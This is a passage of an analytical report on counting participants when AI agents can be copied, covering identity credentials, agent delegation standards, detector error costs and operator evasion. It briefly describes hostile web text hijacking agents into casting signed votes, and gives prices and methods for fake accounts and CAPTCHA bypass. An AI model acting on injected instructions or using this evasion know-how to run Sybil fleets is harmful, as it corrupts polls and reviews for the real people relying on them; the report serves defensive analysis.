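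A higher price also makes other defences more useful. Wagman and Conitzer's voting rule, for example, leaves less to chance when extra votes cost more. With $10,000 at stake, the lead needed to guarantee a win falls from 1,000 votes to 200 when the price of an account rises from $5 to $25. The town's vote without the copies was 400 to 301 against closing the street, so the majority would win with a probability of about 75% at the higher price and 55% at the lower one. This still assumes that the campaigner's supporters don't share the cost.

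The $25 is a price for a type of job, not an offer to answer a local poll. If the town accepted credentials from anywhere, the campaigner could recruit wherever people charge the least. At the 18 cents estimated for Indonesia, 300 people would cost $54. If the town issued its own credentials to residents, the campaigner would have to recruit residents, some of whom would probably tell the council.

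### People who cannot or will not enrol

Porcelli's design excludes anyone without a European identity in a digital wallet, including residents of other countries and people without a suitable device. It also gives the state a new power to stop someone from obtaining more tokens by revoking their identity. World's system requires an Orb nearby and a readable iris. If it mistakes a person for someone else, that person can't try again with different irises.

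Others could enrol but prefer not to, perhaps because they distrust the issuer or object to iris scans on principle. Refusing may also become difficult. World is offering to put Orbs in employers' offices, and an employee who declines would lack the badge that colleagues have on a call.

The same thing could happen on a site that makes credentials optional. Adler and colleagues point out that deceptive accounts may stand out because they have no credential. But once most honest people have one, honest people who refuse to get one will look like bots too.

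Excluding people can change a result, just as copies can. If 140 of the town's 700 honest participants don't enrol, and 120 of those 140 oppose closing the street, 280 people remain on each side. The campaigner then wins by 281 to 280 by voting once. Accepting more kinds of credential would bring some of the 140 back, but would also let people who hold several vote more than once. The town could instead let residents collect a one-time code at the library after a clerk checks their name against a local register. That would help people without a phone or passport, but they would have to trust the clerk with their name.

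## Can agents be tied to the person or firm that runs them?

An agent can carry a credential that identifies its operator, which lets a site count operators instead of agents. Most of the necessary components exist, but no widely used standard combines them. An operator can also run agents without credentials, so counting operators works only on a site that requires a credential from everyone, including people who don't use an agent.

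Many sites have good reason to admit agents. In mid-October 2026 Cequence, which sells bot detection, examined 281,627 visits by agents to sites in five industries. In about 85% of the visits, the agent only read pages or compared products, and in about one in seven it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). A ticket seller may be happy to serve customers who use agents, but if it allows two tickets per customer, it needs to know how many customers 500 agents represent.

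### From an operator to a request

A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Signatures can connect an agent to its operator in four steps:

1. **Root credential.** An issuer checks who the operator is and signs a statement that ties this person or firm to a public key.
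2. **Delegation.** The operator signs a statement such as "the agent with this key may answer polls for me until 31 December".
3. **Request.** The agent signs each request it sends, for example a yes vote in the town's poll at 14:05.
4. **Count.** The site checks all three signatures and looks up whether this root has already used its allowance.

Starting another copy of the agent gains the operator nothing, because the copy's signatures lead to the same root.

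Suppose the town lets agents vote and receives 1,000 answers. Of the agents, 500 have the same campaigner as their root, and they all vote yes. The other 500 each have a different resident as their root, and they vote 200 yes to 300 no.

| What the town counts | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| roots | 201 | 300 | 40% |

The campaigner's other 499 agents no longer affect the result, so the town doesn't have to find them. The campaigner would need another 100 roots to win by 301 to 300. These would cost $2,500 at the $25 median price for jobs that include credential fraud.

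The right limit depends on what the agents do. One vote per person or firm makes sense in a poll, but a price-comparison firm may have 500 agents reading fares. An airline could let them all in and limit only their total number of requests.

### Web Bot Auth

The design with the most industry support is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by employees of Cloudflare and Google, describes the 1 September version. An agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the site fetches the keys to check the signature.

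Without signatures, a site has to rely on the name an agent gives, which anyone can copy. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. The visits came from attackers testing stolen passwords, and every one went to the sign-in page and failed. There were about one and a half times as many of them as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

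The attackers could not have produced the real agent's signature. But the marketplace needed to know that the real agent always signs its requests before it could reject the attackers' requests for being unsigned. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence about who sent a request, since most web requests are unsigned.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

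Addresses are therefore a poor way to count operators. In the town's poll of 1,000 agents, one campaigner runs 500 and 500 other operators run one each. If all the agents use one company's product and sign with that company's keys, the town sees one address for 501 operators. If the campaigner writes their own software instead, they can publish 500 keys at 500 addresses and look like 500 providers.

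### Delegation

The position paper *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that people need explicit ways to give agents authority and to identify them as AI. Work on this builds on OAuth, which lets someone give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password.

Otsuka and colleagues describe an "on-behalf-of" token that ties an agent to its user. The agent presents its own credential and its user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. A site can then count participants by the user field, regardless of how many agents each user runs.

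The user field identifies an account, so the count is only as reliable as the checks on who can open accounts. A campaigner with 500 email accounts could appear as 500 users, each with one properly authorised agent.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to trace. If a resident's assistant hires a second agent, which hires a third, no standard in production lets the town link the third agent's vote to the resident. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a woman's agent uses a browser that runs on another company's computers, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The signatures prove that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

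Many organisations do not even distinguish their agents from one another. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% treated each agent as having its own identity, while 45.6% ran agents on shared access keys. The recipient of a request made with a shared key can't tell which agent sent it.

### A person vouches for the agent

Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* proposal lets agents use their owner's anonymous tokens, which is nearly the opposite of Web Bot Auth's approach. A token shows the site that some person vouches for the visitor, but not who the person is or what software they use. Search engines and other declared machines would use Web Bot Auth instead.

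One person can appear on a site as several separate visitors, up to the sum of the quotas of the issuers the site accepts for that period. If a site accepts one issuer that gives each person 20 tokens and another that gives 30, a person's agents can open at most 50 sessions there in that period, even if the person runs 500 agents.

This limit assumes that every issuer is honest. It also fails if people can get more tokens by replacing their pseudonyms, as today's European wallets allow, or by using several wallets.

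Even a perfectly enforced quota would be too high for a poll. The same tokens have to cover a person's ordinary browsing, so Porcelli expects issuers to set the quota well above what reading requires. A quota of 50 would make it harder to copy a whole website, but would let a campaigner vote 50 times.

World, which enrols people by their irises, has a test version of AgentKit, a product that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. A site can ask for proof of a human backer as well as payment or instead of it.

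World later opened the tools to individuals, according to Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans*. Users need a verified World ID, the company's app and a supported agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw. According to Blockchain News, one person may delegate to several agents. A site that gave each "human-backed" agent a vote would therefore still give some people many votes. World ID can produce a separate code for each context. If all of one person's agents present the same code at the poll, the town can count them as one.

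### Registries of agents

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agent registries, went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains up to 13 May. Each entry is a token that belongs to a wallet and can be transferred to another. The owner's wallet is the closest link to the person or firm running the agent, but nobody checks who holds it, and one person can create any number of wallets.

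Registering many agents at once is easy. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of that chain's total. Most entries on all three chains also contain little beyond a name. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

Wallets don't reliably identify operators. The top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. This suggests that BNB Smart Chain has many more independent owners, but two templates account for about 85% of its usable agent descriptions. Thousands of people may have signed up through the same service, or a few operators may have used thousands of wallets.

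Counting wallets can also make unrelated people look like one operator. On Base, one account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Someone who counted only the wallets that first received the agents would have attributed all 6,975 to one operator.

The registry blocks owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as probable Sybils.

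#### Adding a person to the registry

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ERC-8004 and similar systems fail to tie an agent to a human who is liable for it. To add this link, the paper's prototype has the owner pass an identity check, create an entry on a blockchain, and then register each agent under that entry. A biometric check on the owner's device controls who can start the agent, and a cryptographic proof shows that the agent is running the registered program. A site could then count all the agents under one owner's entry as one participant.

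Only the identity check on the owner can limit copies, since 500 copies of a registered program would all pass the proof about the program. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a similar link to a responsible human.

#### Limiting losses instead

When agents trade with one another, a system may not need to count operators. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much money honest agents put at risk with agents they don't know. Each agent decides how much to entrust to others, and a suspicious group can't draw more from honest agents than they have entrusted to it. If honest agents extend $50 of trust to a fraudster, the fraudster can create 500 more agents that trust one another with millions, but together they still can't draw more than $50 from the honest agents. SybilRank was similar in that friendships among fake accounts didn't help unless real people befriended them too. The method suits payments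 but not polls, which have no lines of credit to limit.

### What sites can use today

| Design | What a site can establish | Can it count operators? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | which web address published the key | no | draft standard with several implementations |
| On-behalf-of tokens | which account the agent acts for | only if each operator has one account | usable for one step of delegation |
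| Clear Human Web | that a person vouches for the agent | no, it only limits sessions per person | on paper |
| World's AgentKit | that a verified person backs the agent | yes, if all of a person's agents show the same code | test version, open to individuals |
| ERC-8004 | which wallet owns the agent's entry | no | live on several blockchains |
| Binding Agent ID | which registered person and program | yes, in principle | prototype |

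Porcelli's proposal could be the next to be put into practice. Its web components already exist, but its issuer would need the new European wallets and would have to register under rules that apply from 24 December.

Several reviews from 2026 find that identity standards for AI agents are missing or incomplete. *Toward Web 4.0* notes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters can be counted as distinct entities, and lists this as an open problem. It also found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents had reached final status, although developers often use drafts such as ERC-8004. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

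Otsuka and colleagues explain why a credential for the agent alone isn't enough. An operator can run hundreds of instances under one agent identity, all with the same valid credential, and use them to inflate a vote. Special hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment on a particular machine, but an operator can set up the same environment on more machines. Otsuka and colleagues call for a lightweight defence against Sybil attacks that doesn't require full proof of personhood.

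I think this overstates the importance of agents being unique. The town doesn't need to decide whether two agents are distinct if it can trace both to the same root identity. But it would then need to ensure that no operator has more than one root identity, which for people again requires proof of personhood. Charging a deposit or fee for each agent would avoid that requirement, though richer operators could still afford more agents.

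### Ways around the root

The easiest way to avoid a count of roots is not to sign. In September 2026, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks it reached 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day. The agents logged in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills, all while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

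Pogorelec reports that a browser update exposed them. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic went from almost no use of it to about 98% in about 48 hours. Such a sudden change suggests that one company managed all the browsers, but it doesn't suggest that one customer was behind all the visits. The carrier could still count customers by their accounts. The town has no such accounts, so if it accepts unsigned votes from people, the campaigner's agents can vote unsigned too.

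European wallets will have separate credentials for people and for companies. If the town accepted both, the campaigner could register 100 shell companies and get 100 more votes. The town could ask who owns each company, but the campaigner could pay people to act as owners. Accepting only people's credentials would prevent this, but a firm with 100 employees could still ask each of them to back an agent with their own credential.

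If a key is stolen, Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke it. The provider can delete the key from its published list, but sites keep copies of that list. A site that refreshes its copy once a day could accept the thief's signatures for up to a day after the deletion. Someone who steals a resident's root credential gets only that resident's vote, but the town may count it before the resident tries to vote.

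An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that hostile text on a web page can take over an agent in the middle of a task, while its credentials remain valid. If 100 residents' agents read such a page and vote as it instructs, the town will receive 100 correctly signed votes, each tied to a different real resident.

A key that belongs to one person can be used to follow that person from site to site. Meunier and Major therefore recommend keys that represent a role, a company or a piece of software. This protects people's privacy, but such keys can't be used to count people. *Binding Agent ID*, by contrast, publishes which agents belong to each owner's entry, so anyone can see all of an owner's agents together, even if the entry hides the owner's name.

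Codes that differ from site to site would prevent most of this tracking. Even so, Otsuka and colleagues warn that records of when and where agents asked for verification can reveal how an organisation works. A single site could also still link everything that one person's agents do there, unless it uses a different code for each purpose. For example, if someone uses one agent to ask about an illness on a forum and another to post under their real name, the forum can link the two if both present the same code.

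## How many honest participants are wrongly flagged, and at what cost?

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest people can still flag one honest person for every two copies it catches, because honest people usually far outnumber copies. The harm depends on who is wrongly flagged and what the site does to them.

### From error rates to wrong flags

Suppose one operator runs 200 of a site's 10,000 accounts, and a detector flags 90% of those copies and 1% of the honest accounts. It correctly flags 180 copies and wrongly flags 98 honest accounts, for a precision of 65%.

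Precision falls as copies become rarer. If the operator ran 20 accounts, the detector would flag 18 of them and about 100 honest people, for a precision of 15%. If there were no operator, it would still flag about 100 people. A site with about 100 flags may therefore have no copies.

Methods that link accounts have a harder task because they compare accounts in pairs. The 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and only 19,900 of those consist of two copies. A program that links 90% of those 19,900 pairs and wrongly links 0.1% of the others makes 17,910 true links and about 50,000 false ones, a precision of 26%.

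Each account would have about ten false links on average, so nearly every honest person would appear to share an operator with some stranger. To limit this to 1% of honest people, the program could make only about one error per million comparisons.

#### What clustering can repair

Each copy is correctly linked to about 179 of the other 199 copies, while an honest account is wrongly linked to about ten unrelated accounts. If the errors are random, a site can ignore every account with fewer than 50 links and still catch almost all the copies.

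Some clustering programs make false links more harmful by putting two accounts in the same group if any chain of links connects them. With ten false links per account, nearly all 10,000 accounts would end up in one group. Even with only one false link per 5,000 pairs, or about two per account, that group would contain about 80% of the accounts.

Errors are also unlikely to be random, because people who use the same assistant or belong to the same campaign will match one another repeatedly. All 50,000 false links could come from one group of about 330 honest people who match each other as often as the copies do. The error rate would still be 0.1%, but the site would have two dense groups, and the honest group would be larger than the group of copies.

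Transfers between accounts can also help distinguish copies of one agent from honest people who use the same assistant. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) first groups blockchain accounts that behave alike, then looks for regular token transfers among them. Strangers who use the same assistant rarely send each other money, but families do, so a transfer is weaker evidence in a group of three than in a group of 300.

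### How sure should a site be before it acts?

Let *p* be the probability that an account is a copy. If the site acts against an honest person, the cost is C_false. If it leaves a copy alone, the cost is C_miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If banning an honest person is 20 times as bad as missing a copy, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

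The detector with 65% precision falls well short of the 95% threshold. To reach 95% with the same 180 correct flags, it could wrongly flag only nine accounts, which means a false positive rate of 0.09% instead of 1%. Even that may not be enough, because the threshold applies to each account separately. A batch of flags that is 95% correct overall may include accounts that are only 60% likely to be copies.

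The harm from a missed copy and the harm from a wrongful ban are both hard to quantify. In a poll with a lead of 100 votes, one missed copy would not change the result, but 150 could. A wrongful ban also does little harm to the site itself, so a site that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too low.

### Errors of AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. A site that doesn't allow agents might use one as a first screen, but the detector can't identify an agent's operator.

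Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study. Mikros notes that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

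The likely cause was predictable wording. Detectors of that period often flagged text as AI-generated if a language model could easily predict each next word, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When Liang's team used ChatGPT to make the students' word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays, even though they now contained AI-generated wording.

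The best commercial detectors now make far fewer errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays to an American master's programme. Applicants submitted the essays between 2020 and 2022, so they almost certainly wrote them without AI. GPTZero wrongly labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays as AI-written, depending on the year, and Pangram at most 0.1%. The error rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

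Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and one wrong flag was enough to count the applicant as an AI user. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, at any confidence level, the two detectors flagged between about 5% and 12% of applicants. Errors would add up faster on a forum. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of posts and its errors were independent, someone with 100 posts would have a 26% chance of at least one wrong flag.

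*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, so it is weaker evidence than the admissions essays.

#### Free detectors

A small site may prefer free detectors, but these vary widely in how often they flag human writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of these human-written texts. Three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged less than 1%.

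Park and colleagues used the same cut-off score for every detector and didn't tune any of them, which probably explains much of the worst one's 100% error rate. They also tested no AI-written texts, so the detectors with few false positives may be good at recognising human writing or may simply flag very little. Professional editing by a human made one detector more likely to flag a text and another less likely.

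#### People who use AI to tidy their writing

A bigger problem today is that many honest people use AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of abstracts from published papers. Pangram flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 64% of the improved ones. It flagged 80% of the improved abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% of the improved abstracts from the earlier period and 49% of those from the later one.

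The detectors correctly flagged text that a model had changed, and the prompt allowed more than grammar corrections. But a person still supplied the ideas, and a site that treated these flags as evidence of copies would be wrong about most people who used AI this way. Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-written texts through a program designed to fool detectors, after which Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4%. These detectors are thus much more likely to flag an honest person who asks an assistant for help than an operator who tries to evade detection.

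Whether a text is flagged as AI-written can depend on which detector a site buys. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram flagged AI use and GPTZero did not. A site could choose to act only when both detectors flag a text, which would reduce wrong flags but miss more AI text.

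### Who is most exposed?

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 490 of the site's 9,800 honest users share a habit that triggers the detector 15% of the time. They would receive about 74 of the 98 wrong flags. The other 9,310 would receive the remaining 24, a rate of about 0.3%.

People in one household or network may share an internet address, a computer and a payment card. A couple who vote from the same laptop, for example, look very much like one person voting twice. This mistake is hard to avoid because these shared details are among the better signs of a shared operator.

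People who use assistive software may behave like agents. Someone who dictates text enters whole sentences at once, and someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no mouse path. Hidden instructions meant to catch machines can also catch blind people, because a screen reader may read out text that sighted visitors can't see.

Members of a real campaign can also be wrongly flagged. If a cycling club emails 300 members a suggested comment on the street closure, the comments they submit may be more alike than those from a careful operator's AI copies.

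Honest participants who use the same popular assistant share a model and harness, and their texts tend to converge. They are probably the largest group at risk of being wrongly flagged, and the one most likely to form a dense cluster.

Some people may also be wrongly flagged because of how they naturally write. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. Among posts of equal length, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums. The absolute difference was small, about five posts per 1,000. The study also used only one old detector and inferred who was autistic from where people posted. Its results are a reason to test current detectors for the same bias, but not evidence that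 they have it.

#### When the real author is missing

Programs that attribute texts to authors can have a bias that ordinary tests miss. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, collected comments from Reddit users who had stated their native language, gender or year of birth. They trained a program on groups of 4, 8 or 16 users, then had it identify who wrote new comments. Its error rates did not differ significantly between native and non-native speakers, men and women, or older and younger people.

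Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the group, so the program had to pick someone innocent. It tended to pick a person of the same native language status, gender or generation as the true author, although not every comparison was statistically significant. The tendency was stronger for non-native speakers when they all shared a native language.

A site that searches for an operator is often in this second situation, because the operator may have no personal account there. If the operator's first language is Polish, the search may tend to wrongly flag other Polish speakers. Letting the program answer "none of these" would avoid some of these errors, but the experiment didn't include that option.

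### Excluded as a Sybil

The largest exclusions of suspected copies have probably come from airdrops, in which a blockchain project gives free tokens to its early users. Some people open thousands of wallets to claim more tokens.

Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* describes how the analytics company Nansen screened 1,297,203 wallets for the Linea network, all of which had already passed a proof-of-humanity check. Nansen's first pass flagged 50.45% of them. It then raised the threshold to spare people who use a few wallets for ordinary reasons. This lowered the share flagged to 39.85%, clearing about 137,000 wallets.

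Polk says the process favoured precision over recall, and staff checked a random sample of clusters by hand. But he gives no estimate of how many exclusions were wrong, and the method is proprietary. If 1% of the final flags were wrong, about 5,200 wallets unfairly lost their tokens. Their owners could file a dispute.

LayerZero, which connects different blockchains, recruited its users to help find people posing as many users. *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024) announced that people who reported themselves within 14 days would keep 15% of their tokens. Those caught later would get nothing, and whoever exposed them would receive 10% of the forfeited tokens.

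An honest user had little reason to confess falsely, because taking the 15% was better only for someone who thought their chance of exclusion was above 85%. However, LayerZero's examples of Sybil activity included using certain popular apps and moving one cent back and forth between blockchains, either of which a person with a single wallet could have done. A detector that applied such a definition without error would still wrongly exclude people.

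LayerZero first suspected more than 2 million addresses, then narrowed its criteria and published a preliminary list of about 800,000, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*. When it opened the hunt to the public, it received over 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours and paused the programme. ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024) says some users complained of knowingly false accusations and tried to have the accusers' GitHub accounts removed, but a new account soon appeared with a new list.

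LayerZero's chief executive proposed that informers pay a bond of about $60. Under the decision rule above, this would achieve little. Suppose a report names 20 wallets, the minimum under LayerZero's *sybil report* rules, and each is due $300. The informer would gain $600, or 10% of the total. If informers lose the bond when a report fails, reporting pays whenever the chance of success exceeds 60/660, or 9%. Requiring informers to be 95% sure would take a bond of about $12,000.

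The number of honest users who lost out is unknown. DL News reported that people who called themselves legitimate users complained about LayerZero and another project, ZKsync, and got no public reply. Some were probably honest, but an operator with 500 wallets would make the same complaint, so the complaints don't show how many.

### Wrongful bans and rejected answers

Figures on social media bans are much larger, but they rarely separate suspected copies from other violations. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, quietly make it less visible or suspend an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. That 30% isn't the error rate for all moderation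 decisions, since people who know they broke a rule are presumably less likely to appeal.

Users can also take disputes to outside bodies, whose results differ. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* cites the 2025 transparency report of one such body, User Rights, where 84.4% of concluded proceedings went against the platform. Another, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, could not see the disputed content in more than 7,000 cases and decided those by default. Users won 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content.

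Account suspensions are especially hard to review. In the vast majority of these disputes, platforms could not or would not give the Appeals Centre the content it needed, according to MyJoyOnline. The Centre's decisions are also not binding.

In paid surveys, each error does less harm, but errors may be common. When Zhang and colleagues gave their survey to people in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests for AI agents. If 100 of 10,000 respondents are agents and the tests catch them all, researchers who reject anyone who fails a test will turn away those 100 and about 240 honest people. Each honest person rejected loses about a dollar, and perhaps some of the approval rating that gets them more work.

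### What to do with a flag

A site has several choices besides a ban, and they differ greatly in what they cost a wrongly flagged person.

| Response | What an honest person loses | What happens to a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | the account, its history and perhaps money | it is gone until the operator opens another account |
| Count the account for less | some influence, perhaps without knowing it | it keeps some influence |
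| Count a group once | nearly all influence, if the group is large | the whole fleet has one voice |
| Ask for more proof | time and privacy, or the account if they can't comply | it becomes more expensive to run |

Down-weighting flagged accounts harms honest people less than banning them, but it leaves the operator with more influence. Suppose the site with 10,000 accounts holds a vote and gives each of the 278 flagged accounts a weight of 0.35, their average chance of being honest. The 98 honest people among them lose the equivalent of 64 votes, compared with 98 under a ban. But the operator's 200 copies keep the equivalent of 83 votes, compared with 20 under a ban. Honest people also can't object if they don't know that their vote counts for less. Down-weighting may be acceptable for ranking restaurant reviews, but it is hardly acceptable in an election.

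Asking for proof usually does less harm than banning, because most honest people can clear themselves. Suppose a missed copy costs the site $5 and a wrongful ban costs a person $100, which gives the 95% threshold again. Suppose also that a check takes $2.50 worth of a person's time and stops 80% of copies, while 2% of honest people can't complete it and lose their accounts. Checking an honest person then costs that person $2.50 + 2% × $100 = $4.50 on average, and checking a copy saves the site 80% × $5 = $4 on average. The threshold falls to $4.50 / ($4.50 + $4), or 53%, so the detector's 65% precision is high enough to justify a check.

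The check would exclude 144 copies and about two honest people, compared with 180 copies and 98 honest people under an immediate ban. But if 5% of people can't complete the check, the average cost rises to $7.50 and the threshold to 65%, and the benefit disappears. A check that requires a passport or an iris scan could easily exclude that share of people in some groups.

A site can combine these responses. *BRN to TRN Airdrop* (Baj, 2025) describes how the blockchain project t3rn sorted 185,480 wallets. Wallets that looked human passed, while new or suspicious ones had to collect proofs such as an email address or a verified exchange account. In groups of two to nine, only the wallet with the most tokens could claim, though the owner could first move the other wallets' tokens into it, up to a limit. The project excluded groups of ten or more.

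This approach reserves the harshest response for the groups that are least likely to be a family or a developer's test wallets. It still assumes that each small group has one owner, so if three people in a household form a group, two of them must hand their tokens to the third. A club with 12 members who behave alike would be treated more harshly than the household because it is larger.

#### Appeals

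Whatever the response, some people will need to appeal, and a flag for being a copy is hard to rebut. Someone accused of sharing an operator with 179 strangers has to show that no connection exists, and may not know what evidence the site used. An accusation of posting an insult is easier to contest because the accused can point to the post.

Human reviewers who judge only by writing may not be able to tell whether a flagged account is honest. In a separate test, Isley and colleagues had admissions staff assess 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. About a third of the essays that staff suspected were ones GPTZero had classified as human-written. A larger share of such suspicions would be wrong in the 10,000-account example, because only 2% of those accounts are copies. Reviewers also need evidence from account records, payments and timing.

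*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model systems that summarise the evidence for a reviewer and draft an explanation for the user. These systems could make appeals faster, but operators can also use models to write convincing appeals for every copy.

Many honest people won't appeal. If half of the 98 appeal and all of them succeed, the other 49 remain excluded. Even a resident who appeals successfully loses her vote if the town bans her on the last day of its poll and restores her account a week later. The town could prevent this by letting flagged residents vote provisionally and deciding their appeals before it announces the result.

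## How hard is it for an operator who adapts to escape detection?

An operator who knows how a site looks for copies can usually get some of them through. Often this takes little effort, because on many sites replacing caught copies costs less than disguising them. In published tests, operators who adapt have beaten or badly weakened most fixed detectors, though a detector that retrains on the new behaviour recovers some of its lost performance.

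A site can also run several checks at once. The operator may then have to add random delays to blur the copies' timing, give them personas to vary their style, and rent credentials so they pass as people, which together take more work and money than evading a single check.

### What a copy costs and earns

Take a restaurant owner who wants favourable reviews. Let V be the value of a review that stays up, A the price of an account, M the price of model use, and H the price of giving the account its own hardware and network connection. If the site catches a share *q* of the accounts before their reviews count, each lasting review takes 1/(1 − *q*) accounts on average. The profit per lasting review is

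V − (A + M + H) / (1 − *q*)

The best figures for A come from *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with banks of SIM cards rent out numbers that can receive these codes. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

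Paying for a verification does not always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At $0.26 per attempt, a buyer who also pays for failed attempts would spend $1.24 per account with the first vendor and at most $0.29 with the second.

The cost of using a model varies more widely. Westwood put a survey answer at five cents, while the one agent that escaped all of Zhang and colleagues' tests cost $6.23 per survey. The two agents did different work, so disguise doesn't explain the whole gap, but careful behaviour clearly costs money. Musser made an early estimate in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), calculating that a model would save propagandists money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable, and that a very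 reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

Hardware and network costs are harder to estimate. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven services that solve CAPTCHAs for $0.10 to $5 per 1,000. These services always got past the puzzles, but they succeeded only 23% of the time against a Google system that scores visitors without showing a puzzle. AI agents passed that system once they ran in a browser environment it already trusted, after which it added no measurable cost per attempt. But 300 copies sharing one trusted environment would probably look like one customer to Google, so an operator who wants them to look separate has to establish many such environments.

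#### A cheap site and a dear one

Suppose one restaurant guide accepts American phone numbers and another accepts only Japanese ones. Suppose also that a review that stays up is worth $2, hardware and network cost $0.10 per account, and each guide catches half the fakes. The other figures are the averages above.

| | American numbers | Japanese numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Account | $0.26 | $4.93 |
| Model use | $0.05 | $0.05 |
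| Hardware and network | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total per account | $0.41 | $5.08 |
| Cost per lasting review | $0.82 | $10.16 |
| Profit per lasting review | $1.18 | −$8.16 |

The owner would lose money at the Japanese guide even if it caught no fakes, while the American guide would have to catch about 80% of them to make the attack unprofitable. The high price of local phone numbers protects the Japanese guide only because it requires them. If a platform accepts foreign numbers, an operator can register accounts wherever they are cheapest.

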